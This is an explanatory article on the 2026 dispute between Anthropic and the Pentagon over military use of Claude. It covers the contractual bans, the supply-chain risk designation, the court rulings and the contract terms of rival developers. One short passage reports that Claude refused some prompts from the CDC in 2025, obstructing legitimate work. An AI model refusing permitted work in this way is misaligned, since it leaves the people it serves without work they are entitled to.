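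In practice, the tender may matter more than the exception. A public body in the EU usually publishes its contract terms when it invites bids, and a bidder that tries to change them risks exclusion. An integrator therefore can't safely attach the developer's usage policy to its bid. It has to either raise the policy's surveillance ban before the deadline, while the public body can still change the terms for every bidder, or choose tenders whose stated purpose the policy already allows.

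## What did the dispute over military use of Claude show?

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two limits on how the US military could use Claude. The military got the model largely through other companies, so the dispute is the closest real case so far to the worked chain, though with a much more powerful customer at the end. The two lawsuits that followed were about how the government punished Anthropic for insisting on the limits, not about enforcing them.

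### How Claude reached the military

Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. In November 2024 it announced with Anthropic and AWS that it would offer Claude on its platform to US defence and intelligence agencies. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partners' platforms.

The partners accepted a special usage policy that was looser than the public one. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

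Judge Rita Lin called this policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or access, change or shut down a model once it was in place. It also could not send out an update, as with ordinary software. It would have had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would have tested before installing. This account came from Anthropic's executives, but the government did not dispute it, despite having strong reason to.

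Unlike a contractual ban, a refusal that a developer trains into a model goes wherever the model goes, and nobody has to agree to it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The refusals took effect without a contract or a lawsuit, but they also obstructed legitimate work.

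### The question put to Palantir

On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude in the raid through Palantir. In later news reports, US officials said that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir, in a way that suggested disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and that Palantir had told the Pentagon about the question. Anthropic said that it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, and that its conversations with partners had been routine and technical.

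Lin's order describes what appears to be the same episode, without naming Palantir or Venezuela. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive speaking to a military software vendor had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The evidence did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. He wrote that Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor" clearly permitted it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

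Both sides therefore agreed that this use was allowed. Michael still listed the question among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described the episode as a dispute over whether the bans covered the operation, and said the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform. That account is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance.

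A developer that cannot see how its model is used has little choice but to ask the integrator, and after this episode it should expect the integrator to tell the customer about the question.

### The failed talks

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's January memorandum soon extended to AI contracts generally. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

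Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI had made possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The two sides disagree about an offer to allow exceptions. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Allowing exceptions makes a ban more flexible, but it can leave a company deciding whether a particular operation goes ahead, which is what the Pentagon most objected to.

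Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

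Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

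### A restriction that did travel down the chain

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write a ban on them into current and future contracts. The ban was in effect a flow-down clause, and contractors took it much more seriously than they usually take such clauses from a developer.

Before Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, many contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, but customers had reacted before any court could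 rule on it.

When a developer's terms conflict with those of a government customer, an integrator will probably side with the government if it can replace the model more easily than the customer.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. Lin granted a preliminary injunction in one case, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation challenged in the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

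On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that it was aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he declared Anthropic a threat. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

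The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. The statute does not require that person to be an adversary.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave these words their broad dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. On this reading, a developer manipulates its model by training it to refuse a task, and denies its use when the model refuses.

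The majority also had a practical concern. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This is a reasonable worry about a model that refuses a task at a critical moment, but a weaker argument against the contractual bans, which could not make Claude stop. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but dropped that claim in the California case and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

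Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government from hostile actors who use deception. Under the majority's definitions, she thought, the law would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions on an article's functioning" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the law's history describes different threats from those the majority identified using dictionary definitions. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling confuses open licence terms with hostile acts.

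Henderson's objection is strong, because almost every software company controls how its product works and withholds some uses of it. The statute also requires the Pentagon to find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But courts defer heavily to the government on such findings, so these requirements may not protect a developer much.

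Her phrase "willing and able" also has an awkward implication. Anthropic was willing to enforce its bans but had almost no ability to do so on the military's systems. Under the majority's reading, a willing developer that hosts its own model and can suspend a customer might be easier to exclude than Anthropic.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026), Katsas said that the Pentagon had given Anthropic work even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. He reasoned that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin replied in effect that the restrictions had been in place for two years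 without trouble, and that the threats began only after the argument became public.

The timing cannot settle this, because Anthropic's final refusal was also its most prominent public criticism. Michael's memo supports both judges' views. In it, he objected both to terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does and to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### Where the appeals stand

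On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company argued the majority had ignored clear evidence of retaliation and had let the Pentagon act without any process beforehand. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. It seems not to have decided by early December either.

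The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, so contractors can use Claude for other customers and civilian agencies can buy it. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models.

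### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether the two bans bound the military, because nobody claimed that the military had broken them. Michael treated the prime contractor's terms as relevant when he wrote that they permitted the operation, but he did not concede that Anthropic could have enforced them against the Pentagon.

If the Pentagon had used Claude through Palantir for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic's clearest claim would have been against Palantir, provided Palantir had promised to prevent such use by its customers. Even if Anthropic had been entitled to enforce Palantir's contract against the Pentagon, it would have faced the same obstacles as Avue, and a successful claim would probably have brought it only money.

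Anthropic also had a direct two-year agreement with the Pentagon, dating from July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. If that agreement contained the bans, Anthropic would have had a better claim over any use the agreement covered. But neither court had to consider what a breach would have cost the Pentagon, or whether any court could have stopped one.

Anthropic could have refused to supply newer models, but it could not have withdrawn the one already installed. Developers with more technical control may now find that control hard to use. Constantin reports that a presidential memo issued in June requires a vendor to get the government's approval before it switches off, weakens or alters a model that the armed forces rely on.

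The bans may still have had some practical effect. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove terms that it could apparently have broken without Anthropic finding out. One explanation is that officials and contractors' lawyers take written limits seriously even when nobody can enforce them. Another is that the Pentagon objected to the bans on principle. Fox News reported that the Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. If that was true, removing the bans would have changed little about how it used Claude, at least in the short term.

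### OpenAI's and Google's agreements

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. Google followed in April. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract, while most of what is known about Google's wording comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site.

| | Anthropic, through partners | OpenAI | Google |
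| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Uses that a special policy allowed | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Mass domestic surveillance "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight |
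| Where the model runs | Systems that Anthropic could not see into | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own safety filters | Not public |
| Developer's role after delivery | Answers feedback and requests | Security-cleared engineers and safety researchers take part | Helps adjust safety filters when the government asks |

OpenAI's technical arrangements look considerably stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI says it can run and update its own filters, so it should be able to detect some breaches and block them without suing. Because the models stay in the cloud, the military cannot install them on a drone that must work offline. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke it, although the June memo may now make it harder to cut off a model in use.

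The wording on weapons is weaker. It forbids using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. If the policy allows a weapon to fire without a person's approval, the clause does too. OpenAI says the contract fixes these standards as they stood when it was signed. The clause cites the Pentagon's weapons directive by its 2023 date, which supports that reading.

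OpenAI's first published wording on surveillance also relied mainly on existing law. After criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 2 March an added term that the model must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. This is an improvement, because agencies have bought such data before, but much depends on how "intentionally" is interpreted. If an intelligence unit bought phone-location records to look for foreign spies near a base and asked the model to summarise everyone's movements, the unit could argue that any surveillance of Americans was incidental.

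In an internal memo that Lin's order describes, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor and wrote this the night OpenAI announced its deal, before the additional wording existed. The criticism applies more to the original contract language than to the filters and cloud hosting, which Anthropic did not have on the military's systems.

Google's terms are harder to enforce than either. "Should not be used" reads more like an expectation than a promise, and the contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If the government can also ask Google to adjust its filters, Google has few ways left to stop a use the government considers lawful.

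### Who should set the limits

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, soldiers would also face different rules depending on which software they used. A ban that makes sense for one weapon can be dangerous for another, because some missile defences have to fire faster than a person can decide.

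Anthropic claimed no authority over military decisions, which Amodei said belong to the Pentagon rather than private companies. It argued that a supplier may decline to sell its product for a particular purpose, especially when it knows the product is unreliable, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Such a refusal does not give the supplier control over military decisions, just as doctors who refuse to take part in executions do not decide whether a state has the death penalty.

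This reply depends on the government being able to use another developer's model. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two bans, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use a worse model, and the companies would have come much closer to making policy. That did not happen in 2026, because OpenAI and Google signed.

Developers can also reply that surveillance law can be looser than their bans. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic and arguing that existing law does not deal adequately with AI surveillance. When the use is secret, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and voters may never learn what they decided. The appeal to democratic accountability is therefore weakest for secret uses.

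This argument is much stronger against a company that wants to approve operations one at a time than against one that states its limits before the government signs a contract. It also supports the Pentagon's decision to find another supplier better than it supports punishing Anthropic. Contractors had already built Claude into their products, so the Pentagon could not have kept the model out just by refusing to buy from Anthropic directly. Lin thought that ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, while the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon use the supply-chain law. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by deciding which military and surveillance uses of AI to forbid.
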